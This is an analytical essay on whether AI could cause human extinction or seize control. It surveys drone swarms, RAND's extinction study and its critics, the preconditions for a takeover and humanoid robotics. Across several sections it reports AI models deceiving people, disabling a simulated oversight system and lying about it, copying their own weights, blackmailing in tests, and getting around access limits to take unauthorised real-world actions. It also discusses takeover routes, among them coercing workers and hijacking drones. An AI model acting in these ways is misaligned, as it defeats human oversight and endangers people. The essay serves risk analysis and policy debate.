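Choussat reports that people still steer most small attack drones, by radio or through a long fibre-optic cable, and leave only the last part of the flight to software. No reliable public figure seems to exist for the share that find and attack targets without human involvement. The known cases are few and disputed. Maas and colleagues mention a United Nations report that a Turkish-made drone may have attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, but nobody had independently verified the claim when CNAS's *The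 Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) described it.

Flying many drones at once is easier than having them choose targets in a real city. Intel flew 100 together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy. On the battlefield, software also has to tell friend from foe, spot decoys and avoid defences. Choussat argues that an attacker who did not care who died could use much less capable software, so full autonomy may arrive sooner for mass murder than for war. This is plausible, but no one has tested it on a large scale. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre expected warfare to shift to autonomous swarms over the next several decades.

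Autonomy would also weaken jamming, one of the main defences, which works by cutting the link between a drone and its pilot and so does nothing to a drone without one. Future drones may therefore fail less often than those in Ukraine, where jamming causes many of the failures. In the formula above, raising the share of drones that succeed from one in four to one in two would halve the cost.

Other defences have improved. Ukraine has hung nets over long stretches of road, and the Modern War Institute suggests that states might hang them everywhere if small killer drones became common. Interceptor drones that destroy long-range Russian drones cost less than 2,000 dollars each, according to a Ukrainian charity that Powers cites, but the United States has spent millions of dollars shooting down Iranian drones that cost tens of thousands. Cheap interceptors make a long defence affordable, but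 they have to be in place before an attack, and no country could protect all its towns at once. Turchin likewise argues that bunkers can protect a few people for months but not a population.

Civilian casualties in Ukraine show what millions of drones do in a war not aimed at extermination. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured by all weapons in October 2026, almost twice as many as a year earlier (*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, 2026). In September, short-range drones caused 562 of about 2,430 civilian casualties, and long-range missiles and drones caused 1,284 (EconoTimes, *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September*, 2026). From January to August, an average of more than 400 civilians were killed or injured every week (Pieder, *At least 15,000 civilian casualties documented in Ukraine in 2026*,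 2026). With two months still to count, civilian deaths in 2026 had passed the total for 2025 (Vivdych, *Three days of daylight drones*, 2026).

At the October rate, drones would take more than 200 years to kill a million civilians. The monitors count only the deaths they can verify, and both armies aim most of their drones at soldiers, so this rate is a poor guide to how many people a deliberate massacre could kill. But it does show that a country can use millions of drones for years without coming close to a global catastrophe.

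### Who would give the order

Most governments that could afford billions of drones already have nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not most modern nuclear weapons. A nuclear power would gain little from a second, slower way to destroy cities. Choussat thinks swarms would appeal more to smaller states that want a deterrent but cannot build a nuclear bomb. Such a state might threaten one enemy's cities, but it would have no obvious reason to attack the whole world and would probably lack the industry to do so.

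Terrorists are more likely to want indiscriminate killing but less able to carry it out. The Islamic State's entire budget for 2015 would have bought 4 million drones at 500 dollars each, so money is not the only obstacle. The group would also have had to store, move and launch them without anyone noticing, and Maas and colleagues doubt that a non-state group could prepare a global attack in secret. Small drones also have a limited range. A commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, an online forum post, pointed out that small drones released from a few shipping containers could threaten only a limited area.

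A mistake or a hacked command system could start an attack without a deliberate order. According to Turchin, the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew to around 100 times what was needed to inflict unacceptable damage on the United States, because planners expected to lose most of it. A drone arms race could also leave a state with far more drones than any sensible plan would use, and software that directed them against everyone would not have to be very intelligent. But most of those drones would be in warehouses in one or two countries, with flat batteries, so an accidental command could cause a massacre near their bases but not across the world.

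Genocide within a single country seems a more realistic danger, and Maas and colleagues list it among the cases that need more research. Mass killing does not require advanced weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, many of them with machetes. But the organisers needed many people to take part. A government with enough autonomous drones would need far fewer, and soldiers could no longer protect civilians by refusing to fire. The death toll could pass a million and still be far below 10 percent of humanity.

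### Drones in a world war

Turchin puts the chance that drone swarms cause human extinction at about 1 percent, but gives no time period or calculation. This estimate seems too high for extinction by drones alone, since they would have to reach every island and remote settlement. Turchin also calls this outcome unlikely and is more worried that drones would help to bring down civilisation in a new world war.

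In such a war, drones could kill people other weapons had missed and damage what the survivors depended on. Maas and colleagues mention attacks on narrow shipping canals, food-producing regions, nuclear power plants and geoengineering programmes. Ordinary missiles could do much of the same damage, and Maas and colleagues note that none of these attacks clearly requires autonomous weapons.

Drones could still cause many deaths by making another catastrophe slightly worse. The largest modelled war between India and Pakistan leaves 2.5 billion people without food. If thousands of drones, rather than billions, attacked ports and grain ships and made that famine 2 percent deadlier, they would kill another 50 million people.

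## Whether an AI system could cause human extinction with existing technologies

Drones alone could not kill everyone, mainly because they could not reach everyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether an AI system could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases. They concluded that all three methods would be extremely difficult, but they could rule out only nuclear weapons.

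### The hypothesis RAND tried to refute

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, Scientific American) describes a team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician who were sceptical of AI doom. They also doubted that policymakers could do much with forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. So they tried to refute their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed.

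One sound counterexample would refute this hypothesis, but failing to find one among three candidates would not prove it. The word "conclusively" also makes it harder to refute, since almost any scenario about future AI leaves some room for doubt.

The team counted only extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. Public debate is usually much less precise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, means literal extinction to some people and collapse or loss of control to others. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It isn't clear that they are estimating the same thing.

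Extinction is worth treating separately because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, evidence of severe disruption does not show that rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail.

Finally, the RAND team assumed that an AI system was trying to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. This avoids a long dispute about what AI systems will want, but it also means the team's findings give no probability of extinction.

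### Nuclear weapons

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a RAND team considered three familiar routes to the use of nuclear weapons: a government gives an AI system a role in launch decisions, the system deceives the people who make those decisions, or it breaks into the command system.

Even if an AI system could launch every warhead in the world, Vermeer expects that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and nuclear winter. Bombing the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

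This is probably the study's firmest result, because it depends on the size of the arsenals rather than how clever the attacker is. It also agrees with the famine models, in which about a billion people survive the largest war. But it covers only a single nuclear war, and an AI system that was still working afterwards could attack the survivors by other means.

### Pathogens and isolated survivors

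The team took pandemics more seriously. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and suggests that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The researchers still thought that somebody could probably engineer pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger.

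A simple formula shows why isolation matters so much. If a disease infects a share *r* of a population *N* and kills a share *k* of those it infects, the number of survivors is

*N*(1 − *rk*).

The table applies this to 8.3 billion people.

| Share infected | Survivors if the disease kills 99.99% of those infected | Survivors if it kills everyone infected |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 84 million | 83 million |
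| 99.99% | 1.7 million | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 840,000 | 8,300 |

If the disease misses 1 percent of people, making it deadlier hardly changes the number of survivors, because nearly all of them are people it never infected. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected and missed only one person in a million would leave more people alive than the few thousand Vermeer mentions.

The number of survivors alone can be a misleading guide to whether humanity would recover. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of a million would have about 100 people left, most of them strangers. An untouched island with the same total population would be much better placed to recover. The RAND team also warned that a small, disorganised population could die out in the next natural disaster, and that a hostile actor might combine several methods so that no single one had to kill nearly everybody.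 Extinction would be less likely if some survivors were resistant to the disease, which is possible.

The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out. That seems fair, because the outcome depends on whether the attacker can find and kill people in hiding, which has little to do with biology.

### Malicious geoengineering

The team thinks an AI system could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and can be made industrially in large quantities. Vermeer writes that releasing a few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's yearly production of plastic, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live.

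The report called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", in a passage that The Sociable quotes. Yet the report also found it unclear how AI would be instrumental. An AI system might coordinate the factories or hide their purpose, but people who wanted the same result could try to do both without it. The scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis therefore depends only weakly on AI.

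Secrecy would be very hard to keep. If 300 million tonnes were produced over 20 years, factories would have to make 15 million tonnes a year without arousing suspicion. Atmospheric scientists have detected far smaller releases, and in 2019 they traced illegal emissions of several thousand tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying chemical to eastern China. People might still misread the evidence or respond too late, but the plan would require a great many people to remain unaware of it for a long time.

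"Malicious geoengineering" is a slightly odd name for this, because Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) uses "geoengineering" for deliberate interventions that aim to lessen climate change, such as a stratospheric cooling programme. Malicious geoengineering and a cooling programme could both end in dangerous warming, but for nearly opposite reasons.

| | Cooling programme that stops | Malicious geoengineering |
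|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To limit warming | To make the Earth uninhabitable |
| Cause of the harm | The machines stop working | The machines work as planned |
| Time the substance stays in the air | One to two years | Hundreds or thousands of years |
| How warm it gets | About as warm as without the programme | Potentially too hot for anyone to survive |
| Best chance to prevent disaster | Restart the injections within months | Stop production before the release |

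Tang and Kemp argue that a cooling programme would need nearly perfect governance for several decades to avoid its worst risks. A malicious programme would also need years, if not decades, of competent management, but in its case ordinary mistakes and interruptions would make the world safer. After a release of greenhouse gases, people could try to mask some of the heat with stratospheric particles, but they would have to keep injecting them for as long as the gases lasted, risking termination shock throughout.

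### The four capabilities, and where robots come in

The RAND team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction.

1. It has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping it, and avoid detection for long enough.
4. It can survive and keep operating without people to maintain it.

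The first condition is a goal rather than a capability, and the team assumed it. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI system that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally, since developers are trying to make AI more autonomous and have already observed scheming and deception. The conditions may also be met together. A system that could run a chemical industry would probably also be good at persuading people, so it would be a mistake to multiply four small probabilities as if they were independent.

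Robots matter most for the second and fourth conditions. The team wrote that an AI system would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to do anything physical with a pathogen. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns for awareness of such risks, replied that an AI system could hire or trick people. That is true at the start, when there are billions of people to approach, but it stops being true as they die.

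AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI," where TAI means transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to reshape society. People run the power plants and make the replacement parts. RAND likewise expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down once enough people had died. To outlast humanity, an AI system would need robots that could do this human work and repair and replace one another.

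An AI system would also need robots to find and kill the survivors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 isolated communities survive the first disaster, and that machines have a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance that they destroy all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. But if the machines can search again, and any community that escaped has only a 1 percent chance of escaping the second time, the chance of extinction rises to about 90 percent. Communities that hid well once would probably hide well again, so 90 percent is too high. Still, the example shows that the chance of extinction depends heavily on whether the machines can keep searching. An AI system without robots might manage a single attack before the power failed, but with robots that needed no human support, it could go on searching for centuries.

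### Losing control with far fewer deaths

The Existential Risk Observatory responded to the RAND study in June 2025. It approved of the focus on what AI systems could do rather than their possible goals, but thought that RAND had asked the wrong question about the number of deaths, because people who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the population. The same share of the world today would be about a million people.

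The Observatory argues that an AI system could take control in a similar way and then, if that were its goal, cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The difficulty of killing 8.3 billion people who are free to resist does not answer this argument. A later article by the same critics, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, describes a hypothetical AI system that kills 1 percent of humanity, or 83 million people, and frightens the rest into submission.

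The Rotterdam figure is a poor guide to how many deaths would force a surrender. German troops were already inside the Netherlands, and Dutch commanders could negotiate with them. The bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941 killed around 0.09 percent of the population, seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam, and Britain did not surrender. Fear is more likely to force a surrender when the attacker can also occupy the country. An AI system without soldiers or robots might do terrible damage and still have no way to enforce its demands.

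But the occupation that followed the Dutch surrender supports the Observatory's larger point, because it shows that control of a country makes later killing much easier. The occupiers murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, nearly 90 times as many people as had died in the bombing. Control gave them time, population records and the cooperation of officials. Most of the Dutch population survived, though, because the occupiers did not intend to kill everyone, and control did not give them a motive to do so.

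After taking over the world, an AI system might cause human extinction without killing anyone. If it prevented all births, humans would die out in little more than a century. None of RAND's scenarios resembles this. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers futures in which AI kills most or all people, intentionally or not, but deliberately leaves out infertility and falling birth rates.

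### Whether three methods are enough

The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. RAND's three researchers were trying to predict the plans of a system that might be far more intelligent than they were.

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a later article by RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, offers part of a reply. It argues that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of physics and computation. This is right, so a very intelligent system should not be treated as all-powerful. But those limits don't show that the list of weapons is complete. A 1930 list of ways to destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb, even though the laws of physics allowed one.

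RAND's critics have not described a fourth method that clearly works with existing technology. *Hardening against AI takeover* mentions poisoned food and water, hacked cars and sabotaged power plants, which could kill many people but would not reach isolated communities. It also makes a more extreme suggestion, sending a large object towards the Earth from space, but nobody has the technology to do this. RAND's analysis of known methods is therefore stronger than its critics allow, but it offers little assurance about a system that can invent new methods.

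The two sides also disagree about RAND's third condition, deception. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to approve critical actions. If an AI system has a 50 percent chance of persuading each of five officials, its chance of persuading all five is about 3 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 59 percent. These figures assume that each official decides independently, but a single forged order might fool them all. The critics agree that an AI system couldn't be sure persuasion would work, but doubt that anyone could protect every dangerous system in the world with this approval rule.

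### Which findings hold up

The Observatory's criticism does not affect RAND's physical results, which are about weapons and the Earth and hold whoever the attacker is. RAND found that nuclear war alone would probably leave survivors, that isolated people would be the main obstacle to extinction by disease, and that enough of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be intentional is less secure. For malicious geoengineering, the team reasoned that production on such a scale would have to be hidden from human observers, and that hiding it would be deliberate. That reasoning holds only while people could stop the production if they noticed it. After a takeover, an AI system would not need to hide it, and might change the atmosphere to suit its factories while being indifferent to people. Sienicki and Sienicki argue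 more generally that catastrophic behaviour does not require malice. Nobody has shown that an indifferent system would do this, but RAND did not rule it out.

The criticism also affects when an AI system would need the other capabilities. A system that already ruled could force people to maintain its computers, so it might not need self-sufficient robots until extinction was close. It would also have less need for deception. It would still need control of physical systems to enforce its rule, and it could not kill its last human workers until machines could replace them. The fourth condition therefore still applies to extinction, but it is much less of an obstacle to a takeover.

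RAND doesn't appear to have published a revision of the extinction study, but its researchers have since moved closer to the question the Observatory wanted them to ask. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which they ran four times with different players acting as senior American security officials. The players faced a massive cyberattack and learned about a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had unknown motives and controlled robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. Before they knew who was responsible, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI system, so a real government that guessed wrong could attack a country that wasn't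 involved.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, then examined three last resorts against an AI system that had spread around the world. The first was to detonate nuclear weapons in space, where the electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and shielded robots might keep working while human communications and power failed. Other nuclear states would probably mistake the launches for a first strike, so an attempt to stop an AI system could start a nuclear war. The second was a worldwide internet shutdown, which Vermeer judged unlikely to be fully effective. The third was to use AI programs that hunt other AI, which Vermeer considered speculative and possibly dangerous. Vermeer's main conclusion was that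 preventing such a situation matters far more than any of these tools.

Vermeer argued in 2025 against halting AI development, because people value its benefits and extinction is highly uncertain. That advice weighs harms against benefits, and it is harder to accept because the original study counted only extinction. This left out much of the possible harm, including a permanent loss of control that spared most people. The team's other advice does not depend on this judgement. Fewer nuclear weapons, tighter restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance would help against human attackers too.

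## Whether an AI takeover would need robots

Extinction would leave an AI system with no human workers, but a takeover could leave most people alive, so it is less obvious that a takeover would need robots. The need for robots depends on how much an AI system could do, and for how long, through people it had hired, deceived or threatened.

### The takeover argument

The argument that AI systems might seize control has four premises.

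1. Intelligence brings power.
2. AI systems can become far more intelligent than people.
3. Their goals may conflict with ours.
4. They can act on the physical world.

Humans dominate chimpanzees, which are much stronger, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay written with extensive help from AI, defends the first premise with many historical analogies. The main objection is that the cleverest people rarely rule. Presidents and generals are powerful because others obey them, and a brilliant physicist alone on an island has almost no power. Defenders reply that the gap in intelligence between machines and people could be much larger than the gaps among people, and that an AI system can run as many copies that share what they learn. That seems right, but even a thousand brilliant physicists on an island would need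 tools, so the first premise depends partly on the fourth.

One technical objection to the second premise is that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, may have built-in limits. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, cites a 2021 study that found experts divided on this. The counterargument is that AI has progressed very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by people. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The objection is much weaker than it was in 2021,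 though a system that excels at mathematics could still be mediocre at politics or war.

Sceptics of the third premise point out that a language model learns to predict text and may have no notion of gathering resources for itself. But developers can only reward behaviour they can measure, which may differ from what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators but no better at giving correct answers. An AI system could also reach almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and was not switched off. Baum imagines a language model that takes over the world to build a giant factory for predicting text. This is far-fetched, but Baum adds that a model with too little understanding of the world to seek resources would probably also be unable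 to take over. A person could also order a capable system to seize power.

The obvious objection to the fourth premise is that software cannot do physical work by itself. One reply is that it could use people to do that work, and another is that it will be able to use robots.

Nobody can derive a reliable probability from these premises. Axios reports that Elon Musk puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 20 percent, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25 percent, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton says that any such number is a wild guess.

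### How much an AI system could do through people

Language models have already shown crude forms of deception and coercion. Baum writes that one model reportedly got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight. Anthropic found models taking harmful actions in test scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, though it has since reported substantial progress against the blackmail. Its newer case studies include a model that coached a person to act as its proxy.

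An AI system could hire people instead of using robots, because most people who take a job don't ask who ultimately benefits. If a system with plenty of money needed 1,000 technicians to run a data centre and its power supply, and 100,000 people had the right skills, it could still hire 2,000 even if 98 percent refused to work for it. But the mines, refineries, factories and ports that supply its equipment employ many millions of people. If 98 percent of those workers refused, the supply of new equipment would collapse. An AI system could rely on a willing minority to run a small operation, but not a whole industrial economy.

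An AI system could also take over robots that others had built. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is mainly about small groups of people using AI to seize power, suggests that hackers could gain control of a military's autonomous systems. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened. An AI system might seize armed drones in the same way and have force without an army, but it would soon need people to charge and repair them.

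### If every human worker stopped tomorrow

To see how much AI systems depend on people, suppose every human worker went home tomorrow and did not return. The table gives rough estimates of how long different parts of the system would last, based on typical fuel stocks and failure rates.

| What fails | How soon | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Production of new AI chips | Within days | The factories need constant servicing and deliveries of pure chemicals |
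| Most of the electricity grid | Hours to several days | Nobody repairs faults or delivers fuel |
| Data centres on backup generators | One to three days after the grid | The diesel runs out |
| A data centre with its own dam or solar farm | Months to years | Parts wear out and small faults build up |
| AI chips that still have power and cooling | About half within seven years | Chips and their memory fail |

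A grid can collapse quickly when nobody responds to faults. In August 2003, an alarm system in Ohio stopped working, so operators did not notice that power lines had sagged into trees. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power within little more than an hour of the first line failing. Restarting a grid is also difficult, because most power stations need outside electricity to start generating.

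The chips would last much longer than the power supply. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That is about 9 faults a year for every 100 chips. Even if every fault were permanent, half the chips would still work after about seven years.

An AI system that killed or drove away its workers today would probably lose most of its computers within a week. But in a takeover, the workers might keep working, because they need wages and electricity too, and water pumps and hospitals run on the same grid as the data centres. A general strike would hurt people within days, while a data centre with its own dam might keep running for months. People could still win, since they can repair things and the AI system could not, but they would first have to agree to strike and then endure the consequences.

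This suggests that robots are not necessary for seizing control but matter a great deal for keeping it. If an AI system needed millions of human workers, they could take control back by refusing to work. Human dictators also depend on workers, and some dictatorships have lasted for generations because the workers could not organise. An AI system that watched everyone's messages might prevent strikes even more effectively, but its rule would still be much less secure than if robots could do the work.

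### How close language models have come

Baum compared the language models of 2023 and 2024 with seven characteristics that earlier writers had thought relevant to a takeover. Baum expressed the risk as

*R* = *P*ₜ × *P*ₖ.

*P*ₜ is the probability that the system is able to take over, and depends on the first six characteristics. *P*ₖ is the probability that a system with this ability would take over and cause a catastrophe, and depends on the seventh characteristic, the system's goals. As a made-up example, if *P*ₜ were 10 percent and *P*ₖ were 20 percent, the risk would be 2 percent.

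The table's right-hand column updates the comparison with information from Binder, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and incidents Anthropic has disclosed.

| Characteristic | Models of 2023 and 2024 | Changes by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Only in narrow areas, such as coding problems | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies |
| Strategy | Poor at even basic planning | Models handle much longer tasks |
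| Manipulating people | Some skill at deception | Models often recognise that they are being tested, and some have lied about disabling safeguards |
| Hacking | Useful to human hackers, but unable to run an operation alone | Models have attacked real computer systems during tests |
| Developing technology | A tool for human scientists | Original proofs in mathematics |
| Economic productivity | Useful, but unable to automate the economy | Much more work in software, but most physical work still needs people |
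| Dangerous goals | Unclear | No sign of a plan to take over, but some actions against instructions |

Baum concluded that the models fell well short of what a takeover would need, mainly because they were so bad at strategy, and that the probability that they could carry one out was low, perhaps very low. That was a fair reading of the evidence then, but it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Their hacking ability has changed the most. Binder reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities.

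Baum's list covers physical ability only under economic productivity, which includes the possibility that AI could automate the whole economy and make people unnecessary. This makes some sense, because Baum also considered a takeover by a single system that quickly outsmarts everyone. But a system could score highly on the other characteristics and still be unable to do simple physical tasks, such as changing a fuse.

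The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for losing control of AI. The systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. In February 2026 it found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. In one laboratory test, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight system, then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to a new server.

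That report also found that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, consistently failed at longer tasks. This finding is already out of date, at least for software, where models now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The length of tasks agents can handle had been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate it would have grown about 2.7-fold between February and December. The finding that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers comes from even older tests, on models such as GPT-4o. It would still be much harder for an AI system to use several of these abilities together for months, while people tried to stop it, than to complete a long programming task.

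Recent incidents outside the laboratory give some idea of what models attempt. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

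According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to tell a local police department about a homicide, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description. A believable message of this kind could bring police officers to a real address without any robot.

In more serious incidents earlier in 2026, models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic found that the models never strayed from the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide the evidence, and that they sometimes tried to stop, which is somewhat reassuring about their goals. Less reassuringly, when Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real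 harm. None of this resembles a plan to take over the world, but it does show that a model can go past a limit merely to finish its task, which is one way defenders of the third premise expect trouble to start.

### General-purpose robots in 2026

To replace the people in the thought experiment, an AI system would need robots that could do many different jobs in places designed for humans. Typical factory robots could not do this. Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, are the main attempt to build robots this versatile.

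Companies shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by Fortune (2026). Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped over 5,000 each, while the American companies Tesla and Figure AI shipped at most a few hundred each. AgiBot's total output has since doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 in three months, Liao reports in *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point*.

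Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. By the higher count, companies have shipped roughly 35,000 humanoids since the start of 2025, or about one for every 100,000 human workers worldwide.

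Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 60 percent of these robots were used for entertainment, research or producing training data rather than ordinary work. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode, however, reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent. The two probably define the categories differently, since renting out dancing robots could count as either entertainment or commerce.

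In factories, humanoid robots have so far been most practical for standardised jobs such as moving materials, sorting parts and inspecting products. Others work in pharmacies without human staff. Manufacturers publish many videos of their robots succeeding but few figures on how often they fail or need help, so it is hard to say what they do reliably. A robot that drops one box in a hundred might be good enough for a warehouse with people nearby, but a similar error rate could be disastrous in a power station with nobody available to help.

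Upkeep is now a bigger obstacle than price. Unitree introduced its small G1 humanoid in 2024 at about 16,000 dollars and the simpler R1 in 2025 at 5,900 dollars, though larger industrial models cost much more. The G1 runs for about two hours on a charge. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, has shown a robot that changes its own battery, but replacing a worn joint or finding a broken wire is much harder, and people still do that work.

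Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 humanoid robots to ship in 2026. TechNode reports a forecast of 60,000, rising to 500,000 a year by 2030, which would require growth of about 70 percent a year. If that growth continued, factories would make 100 million humanoids a year by about 2040. This extends the trend a long way, but the number is not absurd, since car makers already build around 90 million vehicles a year.

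### How fast robots could build more robots

The mines, power stations and factories of an automated economy could together build more of themselves, so the economy would not face the main obstacle to a self-copying drone. Once it no longer needed people, its growth would depend on how quickly its equipment could produce more equipment.

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *AI industrial takeoff*, the technical series behind this estimate, uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A steel mill, for example, needs ore, electricity and machines, and making those machines takes more steel. Binder assumes that human labour is no longer a limit, traces these purchases through the whole economy and calculates how fast the equipment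 could reproduce itself.

A simplified version shows what the doubling time depends on. Let *T* be the number of years a set of machines needs to produce enough to replace itself, including all its inputs. Let *s* be the share of output that goes into new machines, and *w* the share of machines that wears out each year. The growth rate is then

*g* = *s*/*T* − *w*,

and the doubling time is about 0.69/*g* years. Suppose *T* is 1.25 years, *w* is 10 percent and all output goes into new machines. Growth is 0.7 per year, so the economy doubles in about a year. If half the output goes to people instead, growth falls to 0.3 and doubling takes 2.3 years. These numbers are invented, but they show that an economy that still served people well could grow much more slowly than one that did not.

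No existing economy could start growing that fast immediately. The United States mostly produces goods and services for consumers, and would first have to make far more machinery and metal. Energy is also a limit. A reader of *The industrial explosion*, another analysis of this kind, objected that it underestimated how long a solar-powered factory would take to copy itself. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it, so the objection is strong against doubling times of a few months but weak against doubling times of one or two years.

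Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. They probably disagree with those who forecast much faster growth more about whether AI will ever do all the work than about factories. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth, but that automating research alone might not. If a few essential jobs still needed people, they would hold back everything else.

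Binder's figure is a maximum under assumptions about technology that does not yet exist. It is little help in judging how likely anyone is to build such an economy. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Binder argued that competition would make restraint hard to sustain, because physical output brings military power and a country that grew slowly would fall behind. This motive is plausible, though governments have often accepted slow growth to protect jobs or land.

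An AI system that wanted to rule without people would be vulnerable during the years needed to build this economy, because it would depend on human workers while visibly building their replacements. However, it might not have to hide anything if people were building the robots for their own reasons.

### Extinction that nobody intends

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman describe how people might build an automated economy that eventually kills them, without anyone planning it. They present this as a possibility, not a forecast.

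- In 2026, language models become standard for business correspondence in many industries.
- From 2027, humanoid robots become common assistants. They make up perhaps 2 percent of the human-shaped figures on the streets of big cities.
- By 2028 or 2029, people argue about whether robots are conscious, and some places give them legal rights. AI systems advise politicians and later hold office.
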